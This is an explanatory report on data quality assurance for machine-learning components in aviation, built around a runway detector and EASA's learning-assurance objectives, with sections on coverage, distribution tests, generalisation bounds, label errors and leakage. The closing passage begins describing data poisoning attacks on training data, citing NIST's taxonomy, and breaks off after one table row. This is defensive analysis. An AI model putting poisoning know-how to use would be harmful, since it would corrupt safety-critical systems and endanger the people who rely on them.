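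Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, similarly translates a safety requirement for a stop-sign detector. An acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles becomes a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Combined with limits on false detections and position errors, this requirement becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a composite score for how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins requires the developer to justify the threshold, which is important because a composite score could let well-placed boxes make up for missed signs.

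DA-02 requires the developer to write functional, security and interface requirements in addition to the safety requirement. The developer must also write operational requirements for monitoring whether the aircraft is inside the component's operational design domain, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and recording data in service.

### Parameters and ranges

Under DA-03, the developer defines the parameters of the component's operational design domain and traces them to the conditions in which the whole system operates. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the model performs well only in better weather. In exceptional cases they can be wider, because training slightly beyond a limit may improve the model near it. Some parameters exist only because of the sensor, such as image brightness or blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter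 may also depend on another, as with runway lights here:

| Parameter | Values in the runway example |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun ahead, dusk or dawn, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain |
| Surface condition | Dry, wet, snow-covered |
| Surface material | Asphalt, concrete |
| Distance from threshold | 3 to 1 nautical miles |
| Approach angle | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees |
| Runway lights | On at night, on or off otherwise |

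The first four parameters give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Eight of them pair rain with a dry runway, which the engineers rule out as infeasible, and 64 remain.

### What DA-04 asks of the data

DA-04 turns to the data themselves. The developer must write data quality requirements for everything used to train, test and verify the component, and they must cover at least:

- the relevance of the data to the intended use
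- the ability to determine where the data came from
- the annotation process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- traceability from the origin of the data through every processing step
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission
- the completeness and representativeness of the data sets
- the level of independence between the training, validation and test sets

EASA tells developers to start from section 2.3.2 of ED-76A, the standard for navigation databases, and adapt it to machine learning. Much of the list applies to both runway coordinates and images, since both need a known origin, a stated accuracy and protection against corruption. The items on annotation, representativeness and independence are specific to machine learning, because a navigation database has no annotators or separate test set and is not expected to reflect the mix of weather that pilots meet.

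In this objective, EASA uses "integrity" in the narrow sense, to mean the assurance that nothing has corrupted the data during storage, processing or transmission. The other items together cover the broad sense. The paper covers deliberate corruption separately, in its provisions for the developer's organisation. That division suits the way companies assign work, but a wrong label does the same damage whether it came from an annotator's mistake or an attacker.

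The requirements can be stricter at higher assurance levels. For a low-criticality component, EASA might accept some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets. A developer who buys images can treat a later stage, such as delivery, as the images' origin, but must then explain how the source was managed up to that point.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge), and advanced automation in which the human user is at a distance or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the developer must therefore show the correctness, completeness and representativeness of scenarios and knowledge bases as well as training data. It also reports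 that EASA calls the operational domains a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output arose within the declared conditions instead of tracing it to a rule.

The direction seems unchanged for supervised learning. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data. The objective numbers here are those of Issue 2.

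### Six data requirements for the runway detector

A data quality requirement is useful only if it is possible to tell when data fail it. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a dataset meets the requirement "The images shall be representative", so each requirement below has a pass criterion.

| Property | Requirement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Relevance | Every image comes from the camera type and mounting position used on the airliner | Flight records confirm both for every image |
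| R2 Completeness | The training set includes every feasible combination of light, weather, surface condition and material | At least 50 approaches in each of the 64 combinations |
| R3 Representativeness | The test set follows the conditions met in airline service | The share of each listed value differs by no more than a tenth from its share in a year of flight records |
| R4 Label accuracy | Annotators mark the four corners of every visible runway | In 2,000 randomly chosen images, a second annotator finds no unmarked runway, and all corners are within 5 pixels in at least 99% |
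| R5 Independence | The test set shows runways that the developers did not use for training or tuning | No runway appears both in the test set and in either of the others |
| R6 Integrity (narrow sense) | Nobody has changed an image or label without authorisation since its release | Before each training run, every file's cryptographic hash matches a list kept outside the development team |

Small differences in wording can change which test sets pass. Suppose 2% of approaches have low sun ahead. If R3 allowed a difference of two percentage points instead of a tenth of each share, a test set with no such approaches would pass.

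R2 requires at least 64 × 50 = 3,200 approaches, but the 50 is a choice, and no theorem connects it to a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Data that meet all six requirements can still produce a detector that misses too many runways. Hawkins and colleagues accept this for data requirements in general. They ask the developer to justify in a written report that the data make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements. This is a weaker claim than saying that every model trained on the data will meet them.

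The developer has three further objectives to meet before anyone relies on the requirements. DA-05 extends the requirements to data processing in service. If the training software shrinks and brightens the images, the aircraft's computer must do the same. Under DA-06, the developer provides a preliminary architecture that the safety assessors can examine, which here covers the camera, the image processing, the network and the monitor. Under DA-07, the developer validates all the requirements. EASA expects specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

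As with ordinary software, the developer must report derived requirements to the safety assessors (DA-08), and must also validate them (DA-09). Suppose the team can record only six approaches to snow-covered concrete runways at night. It can fly more approaches, generate synthetic images or exclude the combination. Excluding it creates a derived requirement that the display shall switch off in those conditions, when pilots might most want its guidance.

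### Collecting, labelling and preparing the data

DM-01 requires the developer to identify sources and collect data that fit the operational design domain and meet the data quality requirements. For the runway detector, most routine flights would be in clear daylight, so the team has to plan flights to capture scarce combinations of conditions, or extend its data with altered copies of real images or with synthetic images.

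DM-02 requires the labels to meet the data quality requirements and the developer to write and review the rules for annotators. The developer still decides what quality is required if a supplier does the labelling. Good rules cover awkward cases in advance. Hawkins requires the box around a road sign to contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, annotators record a pedestrian's position as the position of the part of the body closest to the road.

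Annotators of the runway detector's data need a rule for when a runway counts as visible. If they mark a runway lost in glare as not visible, the detector's failure to find it no longer counts as a miss, and the score improves although the detector has not changed. One solution is to call a runway visible if a pilot who watches the whole recording can point to it. This rule is stricter on the detector than asking an annotator about a single image, because the pilot can also use the earlier and later images.

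People label inconsistently even when they have rules to follow. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. The method of settling disagreements can also affect how many errors a model makes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The labelling procedure is therefore a design decision that developers should justify and keep under configuration control.

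Objectives DM-03 to DM-05 cover data preparation. The developer defines and documents how the team cleans the data, fills gaps, handles outliers and, for some models, calculates new inputs, such as a speed from positions and times. Each operation can make the data fail a quality requirement that the raw data met. An image taken into low sun may be almost entirely white, much like a faulty file, so a script that deletes faulty files could remove most of the low-sun approaches. EASA therefore expects a mechanism that keeps the data compliant after every transformation. For the runway detector, this means counting the 64 combinations again after cleaning. Filling gaps can also distort the data. EASA mentions replacing a missing value with the mean of the data set, but doing this for a missing height during a descent could put the aircraft far from where it was.

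Under DM-06, the developer divides the data into training, validation and test sets that meet the independence requirement. Dividing the runway images at random would violate R5, because the 600 images from one approach are nearly alike and would be spread across all three sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists this error among the common violations in car data, along with taking all the sets from the same streets in the same weather.

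### Other lists of data properties

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to cars and other series-production road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, list nine data properties from it. AMLAS has four, which developers in any industry can use. The ISO/IEC 5259 series concerns data quality for analytics and machine learning in general, and *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, a European technical report, draws on its second part for characteristics and ways to measure them. Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2025), from the country's AI safety institute, contains a general-purpose list of the same kind, with 24 characteristics. The names do not match exactly, but the lists line up roughly as follows:

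| What the data should do | EASA's Issue 2 | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | Japanese guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the intended use | Relevance | Relevance | No separate property | Relevance |
| Be right | Accuracy, annotation quality | Accuracy | Accuracy, correctness | Accuracy, precision |
| Cover the domain | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness, diversity |
| Have a suitable distribution | Representativeness | Balance | Representativeness | Balance, representativeness |
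| Have a known history | Origin, traceability | No separate property | Traceability | Traceability, auditability |
| Be free of corruption | Integrity | No separate property | Integrity | No separate property |
| Be separate for testing | Independence | No separate property | Independence | No separate property |
| Be current | Timeliness | No separate property | Temporality | Timeliness, currentness |

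The gaps in the AMLAS column are smaller than they look, because Hawkins and colleagues treat two requirements as rules for the process rather than as properties of the data. They require a log of how the team generated the data and a verification set that the developers are not allowed to see. The guidebook's list serves many purposes besides safety. It includes portability, which has little bearing on whether an aircraft finds a runway. It omits independence between data sets, without which a test score means very little. A developer who starts from a general list like this therefore has to add missing properties as well as select the relevant ones.

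AMLAS's four properties of data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance excludes aerial photographs from the training data for a car's camera system, and excludes X-rays from the training data for a medical system if they come from machines that its hospitals do not use. If the car will drive at all hours, completeness requires images in sunlight, under cloud, under street lighting and on country roads lit only by headlights. Accuracy requires correct labels. Balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the patients in the training data were male, although hospitals would use the model for women too.

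Balance and representativeness can conflict. If snow covers the runway in 2% of approaches, a representative data set has 2% snow, while one balanced over the three surface conditions has 33%. A model trained on the representative set has few examples of snowy runways to learn from and may perform badly on them. A test on the balanced set gives snow more than 16 times its real weight, so the overall miss rate does not estimate the rate in service. Hawkins calls for balance in the development data but not in the verification data, which should concentrate on difficult conditions. EASA asks for attention to representativeness in all three sets. The runway requirements are a compromise, with a minimum for every combination in training (R2) and realistic proportions in the test set (R3). Under EASA's paper, the team would probably have to justify the extra snow in its training set.

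Hawkins's stop-sign detector shows how the properties interact. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, recorded in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs not found on British roads to make the data relevant. This still leaves some British signs missing, and the balance requirement is for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. To improve the balance, the team merges rare wildlife warnings into a single class and discards some of the many speed-limit signs. The completeness requirement is harder still to meet, because it covers every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, which is up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection, although some combinations will not be viable.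 Hawkins reports that images of heavy rain were scarce and that synthetic images made up the shortfall.

The main contribution of ISO/PAS 8800 is probably that it derives data requirements by looking for possible failures as well as by working through a list of properties. According to Hawkins's summary, the developer must analyse how the data could be insufficient, what would cause the insufficiency and which safety requirement it could violate. The data requirements must then address those insufficiencies and be traceable to the safety requirements.

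### Who chooses the parameters

Engineers can check most of the runway requirements by counting, but people had to decide that a monitor failing one time in ten was acceptable, that light needed four values rather than ten, and that 50 approaches per combination were enough. The guidance offers little help with such choices. EASA states objectives, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Shahbeigi and Hawkins make the same criticism of AMLAS, although Hawkins is its lead author. They find that it explains what developers need to demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing machine-learning safety requirements or tracing them to the system's requirements.

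Of these judgements, the choice of parameters matters most. If the team had overlooked low sun and counted approaches in low sun as "day", it could have met R2 with flights made around noon. A test set without low sun would also have passed R3, which compares only the listed values. In service, a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain would then have accepted an approach into the sun as an ordinary daytime approach.

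Now suppose that 2% of real approaches have low sun ahead and that the detector misses the runway in 1% of those. Even if it never fails in any other conditions, its overall miss rate is

0.02 × 0.01 = 2 in 10,000

which is twice the limit, although the data met all six requirements. Correct labels and matching hashes would not have helped, because the fault was in the list from which the team derived its requirements.

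Some methods make such an omission less likely. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data and ask what would happen as a result. It can reveal that the data has no pedestrians at night or that labels are misplaced, but it takes a lot of work and depends on expert judgement. The guidewords also work best on conditions that somebody has already listed. Fault tree analysis starts from the failure and works back to its causes. An analyst who asks why a camera might miss a visible runway will probably think of a dazzled sensor, and then of the sun as the cause.

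If the team draws its test approaches at random from a full year of airline flights, low sun will appear at about its real rate even if nobody has listed it. A test set assembled to match the listed shares does not ensure this for unlisted conditions. However, random sampling misses conditions that did not occur that year, such as a new type of runway lighting, and includes very few examples of rare ones.

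## Showing that data are sufficient, correctly labelled and independent

A developer who has written data quality requirements must show that the data meet them. EASA asks for this check throughout data management in its objective DM-07. A short program can check a file format or a hash. Completeness, representativeness and correct labels are much harder to demonstrate, and a data set with all three may still be too small to show that a component meets a limit as strict as 1 miss in 10,000 approaches.

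### Counting examples in cells

To measure completeness, engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals. They then count the examples in each cell, which is a combination of one interval from each parameter. The runway detector's 64 combinations are cells. EASA suggests the same method but lets the developer decide how finely to divide each parameter.

The number of cells grows quickly. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) counted them in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used 100 intervals for relative altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the seconds left until the aircraft are closest, and 9 for the system's previous instruction.

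| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Every combination | 55,296,000 |
| Keep the other aircraft in level flight and ignore the previous instruction | 192,000 |
| Remove cells where no collision can develop | 76,416 |
| Cells that contain at least one example | 2,001 |

Part of the third step is simple physics. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a near-collision, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute. With τ seconds left, only an aircraft within 100 + 3,200τ/60 feet vertically can become a threat. At ten seconds that limit is 633 feet, so cells with larger gaps are excluded.

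The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2.62% of the remaining cells. Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain, and successive rows from one encounter tend to fall in the same few cells. The method's main benefit is the list of empty cells, which engineers can use to design new simulations.

The third step also removes cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, which seems less safe. If an aircraft is below the intruder and descending, a wrong instruction from the network to climb would create the danger. Without those cells, the completeness check cannot reveal a lack of tests for this error. Ignoring the previous instruction could also hide errors that depend on it.

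Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered if it contains at least one example. They accept that this shows only that somebody has tried those conditions, and that the model may still behave wrongly there.

"Completeness" often has a weaker meaning in general-purpose data tools. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI has published 18 data quality metrics, and that researchers who tried them on a set of aircraft engine readings found the readings complete and accurate. Such metrics typically count missing values, so a file with no gaps can get a perfect completeness score even if every flight took place in summer.

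### Comparing distributions

For representativeness, engineers compare the data with the distribution expected in operation. The usual tool is the chi-squared test, one of several that EASA mentions. It adds up the differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose 2% of real approaches have low sun ahead, and the team sorts its test approaches into "low sun" and "other". With two categories and the usual 5% significance level, the data fail the chi-squared test if χ² exceeds 3.84.

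| Test set | Low-sun approaches expected | Found | χ² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 approaches | 6 | 2 | 2.7 | Accept |
| 100,000 approaches | 2,000 | 2,100 | 5.1 | Reject |

The small set passes the chi-squared test with only a third of the low-sun approaches it should have, while the large set fails despite being off by only a twentieth. Under requirement R3, which allows each share to differ by a tenth, the small set would fail and the large one would pass. The chi-squared test measures how unlikely a mismatch would be by chance alone, and with enough data even a trivial mismatch is unlikely.

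Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran into this problem with the same kind of simulation data. The time until closest approach followed its target distribution almost perfectly, but the test rejected the fit however they divided the range into intervals. They turned to measures of the size of the mismatch, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the target share of each interval and Q the observed share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

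Data can be nearly complete and still follow the wrong distribution. For example, the relative altitude data occupied about 90% of the intervals, but most examples lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target distribution was a much broader bell curve. Relative altitude scored 1.04 on a scale where 0.5 or more was treated as a failure.

A second measure, Cramér's V = √(χ²/n), rated the same altitude data "good". EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, so a developer could be tempted to report the more favourable result. Part of the disagreement may come from how the values were calculated, because V should be close to √(2D) for small mismatches, and several of the published values are about a tenth of that.

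The target distribution also needs supporting evidence. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving it from real operations if possible, then from simulations, and from physical assumptions or expert opinion only as a last resort. They had to rely on assumptions for their demonstration. They also tested one parameter at a time, as R3 does, so a test set could pass with the right shares of night approaches and snow but contain no snowy nights.

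These tests are weaker still for images. Engineers can compare the brightness of their images or the time of day with a target, but much of what affects a neural network is in the background, such as fields, roads, car parks and the shape of a shoreline. EASA warns that simple parameters may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It describes an alternative called a distribution discriminator, a program that estimates the probability that a set of images came from the operational design domain. Developers check that this probability is high for images from inside the domain and low for images from outside it, and the images need no labels. A discriminator could detect a difference that nobody had thought to list. But it needs its own examples of the domain, and if none of them show a low sun, it can't show how much low sun the data should contain.

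### What the MLEAP project tried

EASA knew that its objectives lacked proven methods. A two-year European research project to look for some, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ended in May 2024. According to EASA (2024), a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, and their findings feed into the agency's rulemaking.

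The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three uses of machine learning:

- transcribing air traffic control speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which neural networks replace a very large table of instructions.

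The speech and damage models fell well short of their targets. For ACAS Xu, completeness was hardly in question, because the table already lists every permitted combination of input values. Most of the work on data therefore concerned the other two:

| Method | How it works | What the consortium found |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Reduces each image to a point on a plot, where gaps and clusters show up | Lightning images were thinly scattered over a wide area |
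| Search for uncovered patterns | Lists combinations of recorded attributes with few examples | Too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
| Entropy | Measures how varied the pixel values are | Useful as a rough check |
| Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool | Flags labels that a trained model confidently contradicts | Three alarms on the damage images, all false |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of the network the data activate | Some hints, but no single good threshold |
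| Feature space characterisation | Examines how a trained model separates the classes | Inconclusive |
| Comparison with population figures | Compares shares in the data with outside statistics | Women made up half the controller recordings, against about 20% of controllers worldwide |

Some of these results reflect the data as much as the methods. The lightning collection had only 37 images, and Cleanlab found two near-duplicates among the 28 used for training. The three false alarms are weak evidence about Cleanlab, because the consortium had to run it on images the model had already been trained on.

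The MLEAP Consortium concluded that data quality management is immature. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, so developers should combine several, some before training and some after, and have experts interpret the results. The consortium called a consistent, absolute assessment of either property an open challenge. As a first step, it suggested that developers document which methods they used and why those were enough, which for now would leave regulators assessing that justification rather than a score.

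### Generalisation bounds

Another approach is to calculate in advance how much worse a model could perform on new data. The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its average error in operation. A generalisation bound is a statement of the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the gap is smaller than ε, except with a small probability δ that the developer happened to draw an unlucky training set. EASA's objective LM-04 requires developers to provide bounds of this kind. The classic version comes from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and EASA gives it in this form:

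G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension d measures the flexibility of the family of models from which training selects one. It is the largest number of examples, suitably placed, that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. The single neuron described earlier, with its four weights and one constant, has d = 5. With N = 30,000 and δ = 0.05, its gap is below

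√[(5 × ln(12,000) + ln(20)) / 30,000] ≈ 0.041

The neuron's error rate in operation could therefore be up to 4.1 percentage points higher than in training, while the runway detector's whole allowance is 0.01 of a percentage point. Reducing the bound to that figure would take about 11 billion examples, even for a model with only five adjustable numbers. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, the gap could still be almost 9 percentage points after training on a billion examples.

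The VC bound is very loose because it must hold for any data distribution and for every model in the family, including models that training would never select. It also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the conditions met in operation, which developers of a runway detector would struggle to show.

The MLEAP Consortium calculated several other bounds for its own models. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. After training, the bounds ranged from 15 to 4,642 for the damage detector, which has 7 million parameters, and started at 7 for the speech model, which has 310 million. The consortium estimated that large networks would need more than about a billion training examples. Only the bounds for ACAS Xu were usable, between 0.008 and 0.1, because each of its networks has about 13,000 parameters and was trained on about 13 million examples.

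Even 0.008 is 80 times the runway detector's limit. A small average gap also does not guarantee correct instructions. ACAS Xu chooses the manoeuvre with the best score, and the scores of two manoeuvres may differ by only about 1%, so a slight error can change the choice. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* therefore expresses confidence in the bounds only for moderately sized networks.

EASA accepts that bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It points developers to bounds calculated from test results, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

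### How many approaches are enough

If the detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants this chance to be no more than 5% for a detector that misses 1 approach in 10,000. This requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,960

After about 29,960 approaches without a miss, the team can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If there is one miss, the team needs about 47,400 approaches to make the same claim, and if there are three, it needs about 77,500.

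The test is also hard to pass. A detector whose error rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that error rate still fails about a quarter of the time. EASA warns that a team that responds to a failure by changing the data or retraining may need a new, independent test set.

The overall rate is a poor guide to the rate in particular conditions. The 64 combinations leave out the runway lights and the approach angle. Including the lights raises the number of combinations to 112, because the lights are always on at night but can be on or off in the 48 combinations at other times. Dividing the average approach angle into ten bands raises the number to 1,120. If the team then adds wildfire smoke, only for dry runways with the lights on, there are 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 more combinations, for a total of 1,200.

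Spread evenly, 29,960 approaches provide about 25 per cell. With no misses in 25 approaches, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate in that cell is below

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

A detector that missed one runway in twenty whenever there was smoke at dusk would have a 28% chance of passing all 25 approaches. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 in every cell, the team would need about 36 million approaches. Spreading approaches evenly across cells would also break R3, but a test set in realistic proportions would leave many rare cells empty. The team therefore has to choose which cells to test more, and use physical reasoning or a conventional monitor to cover the rest.

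These figures all assume independent approaches. At 600 images per approach, the camera reaches 30,000 images after only 50 approaches, but it would be a serious mistake to put 30,000 into the calculation, because glare carries over from one image to the next. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent examples as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of images, m the number per approach, and ρ the correlation between images from the same approach. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 images are worth about 490 independent ones. If every image in an approach succeeds or fails together, they are worth 50, and 50 approaches without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 6%.

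Whole approaches can depend on one another too. Twenty aircraft that land on the same runway within an hour face the same sun. If the airline wants to use the detector at airports it has never filmed, the number of runways may matter more than the number of landings. Suppose the team chose the 100 runways in the test set at random, and the detector works on all of them. The team can then be 95% confident that the detector works on at least 97% of such runways, however many times aircraft landed on each.

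### Wrong labels

A test compares a model's output with labels, which can themselves be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

Newer work has examined data closer to those used by the pedestrian and runway detectors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four collections, two of them street scenes for driving research. They had annotators mark every object they could find, then asked at least 11 people what each object was. This table covers only clear cases, where the object was at least 40 pixels high and the annotators largely agreed. The percentages are relative to the number of objects in the original labels.

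| Collection | Object not labelled | Box misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The new labels for KITTI contain 60% more objects than the old ones when small and doubtful objects are included. The 60% increase is not an error rate, because KITTI's creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Experts who checked a sample found that the new labels still missed 11.6% of visible objects.

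The choice of labels greatly changed the test scores. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not tuned to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings mostly stayed the same across the four collections, but on KITTI Grounding DINO overtook YOLOv8-L. A likely reason is that YOLOv8-L had learned the original annotators' habits, including which objects to ignore, and this raised its score against the original labels.

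Much smaller label error rates matter for the runway detector. If 0.1% of the test labels were wrong, a far lower rate than in any of these collections, a perfect detector would disagree with the labels about 30 times in 30,000 approaches. A detector exactly at the limit would be expected to miss only 3 runways, a tenth of the number of label errors.

The team can check 30 disagreements by hand. However, if it checks only disagreements, every label it corrects will improve the score, and it will never find the approaches in which both the annotator and the detector missed a runway in the glare. To find those misses, somebody has to recheck labels that the detector agrees with.

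Requirement R4 includes such a check, but it is weak. If a second annotator finds no unmarked runway in 2,000 randomly chosen images, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate of unmarked runways is below 0.15%. If the same rate applied to whole approaches, up to 45 of 30,000 labels could be wrong. To show that the label error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the second annotator would have to check nearly 30,000 labels and find no errors, which amounts to labelling the whole test set twice.

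Software that searches for suspicious labels can reduce the work, but it misses many errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on the real errors they had found. The best method took the objects that a detector reported but were missing from the labels, and ranked them by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Several of the more elaborate methods did worse, although they had done well in earlier studies in which researchers added artificial errors to clean labels.

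Many annotation errors originate before labelling starts. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of annotation error in the automotive supply chain. Besides wrong classes and badly drawn boxes, they include ambiguous instructions, poor hand-offs between companies, and annotators who do not know what the labels are for. Such causes tend to produce the same mistake repeatedly. Two annotators who follow the same unclear rule will agree, so comparing their labels will not expose the mistake.

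All of these are honest mistakes. An attacker who changes labels on purpose can choose the ones that do the most harm.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage happens when information from the test set reaches the model during development, so that the test score partly measures memorisation. Suppose the runway images are split at random, which R5 rules out, and 80% go to the training set. A test image from the middle of an approach has neighbours a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that neither is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of such test images have a near-duplicate in the training set.

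*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) divides LARD, a public collection of runway images, by runway instead of by image, so that images of the same runway do not end up in different subsets.

EASA says that for safety-related applications the test set should have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. A random split literally satisfies this if no two images are identical, even when very similar images end up in both the training and test sets. Comparing hashes would not reveal the overlap, since changing one pixel changes the hash. In the MLEAP dent photographs, Cleanlab found no exact duplicates among 3,659 training images but flagged 143 as near-duplicates. Developers therefore have to define independence by whatever makes examples alike, such as a shared runway, flight, patient or hospital.

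Leaks can also occur during data preparation. If the team fills in missing heights with an average calculated over all its data, the training set contains some information from the test set. This leak is usually small, and the team can avoid it by calculating the average from the training set alone. Leaks are harder to rule out with a ready-made network. If its supplier trained it on pictures from the internet, the runway team may have no way to find out whether those pictures included its test runways.

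### Synthetic images and labels made by models

Filming and labelling tens of thousands of approaches is expensive, so developers also generate images and use models to produce labels. The software that generates an image sets the runway's position, so it can calculate exactly where each corner is. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the runway collection in this way, with precise labels for hundreds of airports with more than one runway. The original LARD took most of its pictures from Google Earth and added hand-labelled footage of real landings.

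Generated images have correctly labelled corners, but they contain no glare, rain or dirt on the lens unless somebody adds them, and the added effects may be unrealistic. Testing a detector on 30,000 simulated approaches in low sun measures its performance on simulated images, which may differ from its performance on real ones. EASA therefore prefers test sets of real data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at the edge of the aircraft's permitted range of flight.

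When the same model labels both the training and test data, testing can fail to reveal its labelling errors. Suppose a large model labels all the runway images and misses the runway in 1 approach in 1,000, always in glare. A detector trained on these labels learns to miss the same runways. Its output then matches every test label, so its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Testing more approaches would not help, because the model would make the same labelling error in those too.

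Asking people to confirm a model's suggested labels is a weaker check than it may appear, because the suggestions can influence their answers. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a proposed class with others who did not. For kitchen objects in COCO, a proposal raised the share of people who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points on Cityscapes and absent on KITTI, so it probably depends on how hard the objects are to recognise. The proposals in that study came from other annotators, but there is little reason to expect people to be less influenced by a computer's suggestions. For a test set, it is safest to have people label at least a random sample without seeing any proposal.

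Machine-generated labels are acceptable when the machine's output is correct by definition. This is true of ACAS Xu, whose networks have to reproduce an existing table. EASA makes an exception for such surrogate models and allows a test set made up entirely of data from a high-fidelity model. Engineers then have to establish by other means whether the original model gives safe instructions.

Altered copies of real images are a third way to get more data. The MLEAP Consortium made 20 copies of each lightning photograph and 5 of each dent photograph. The copies filled gaps on the plot of lightning images, which suggested better completeness. They also distorted the pattern of the dent images, which suggested worse representativeness, and the entropy analysis indicated that the copies added little new information. Twenty versions of one lightning strike may help a model learn, but they count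 as one example in a sample-size calculation. They all belong in the same set as the original.

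## How data poisoning works and why testing can miss it

The checks described so far, such as reviewing a random sample of labels or counting approaches per cell, are meant to find accidental faults that are common enough to turn up by chance. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters training data, and can make only a few changes that look ordinary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a classification of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

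### What the attacker wants

| Type of poisoning | Effect on the model | Example for the runway detector | Do ordinary tests show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Performs worse on everything | Misses runways everywhere | Usually, because accuracy drops sharply |
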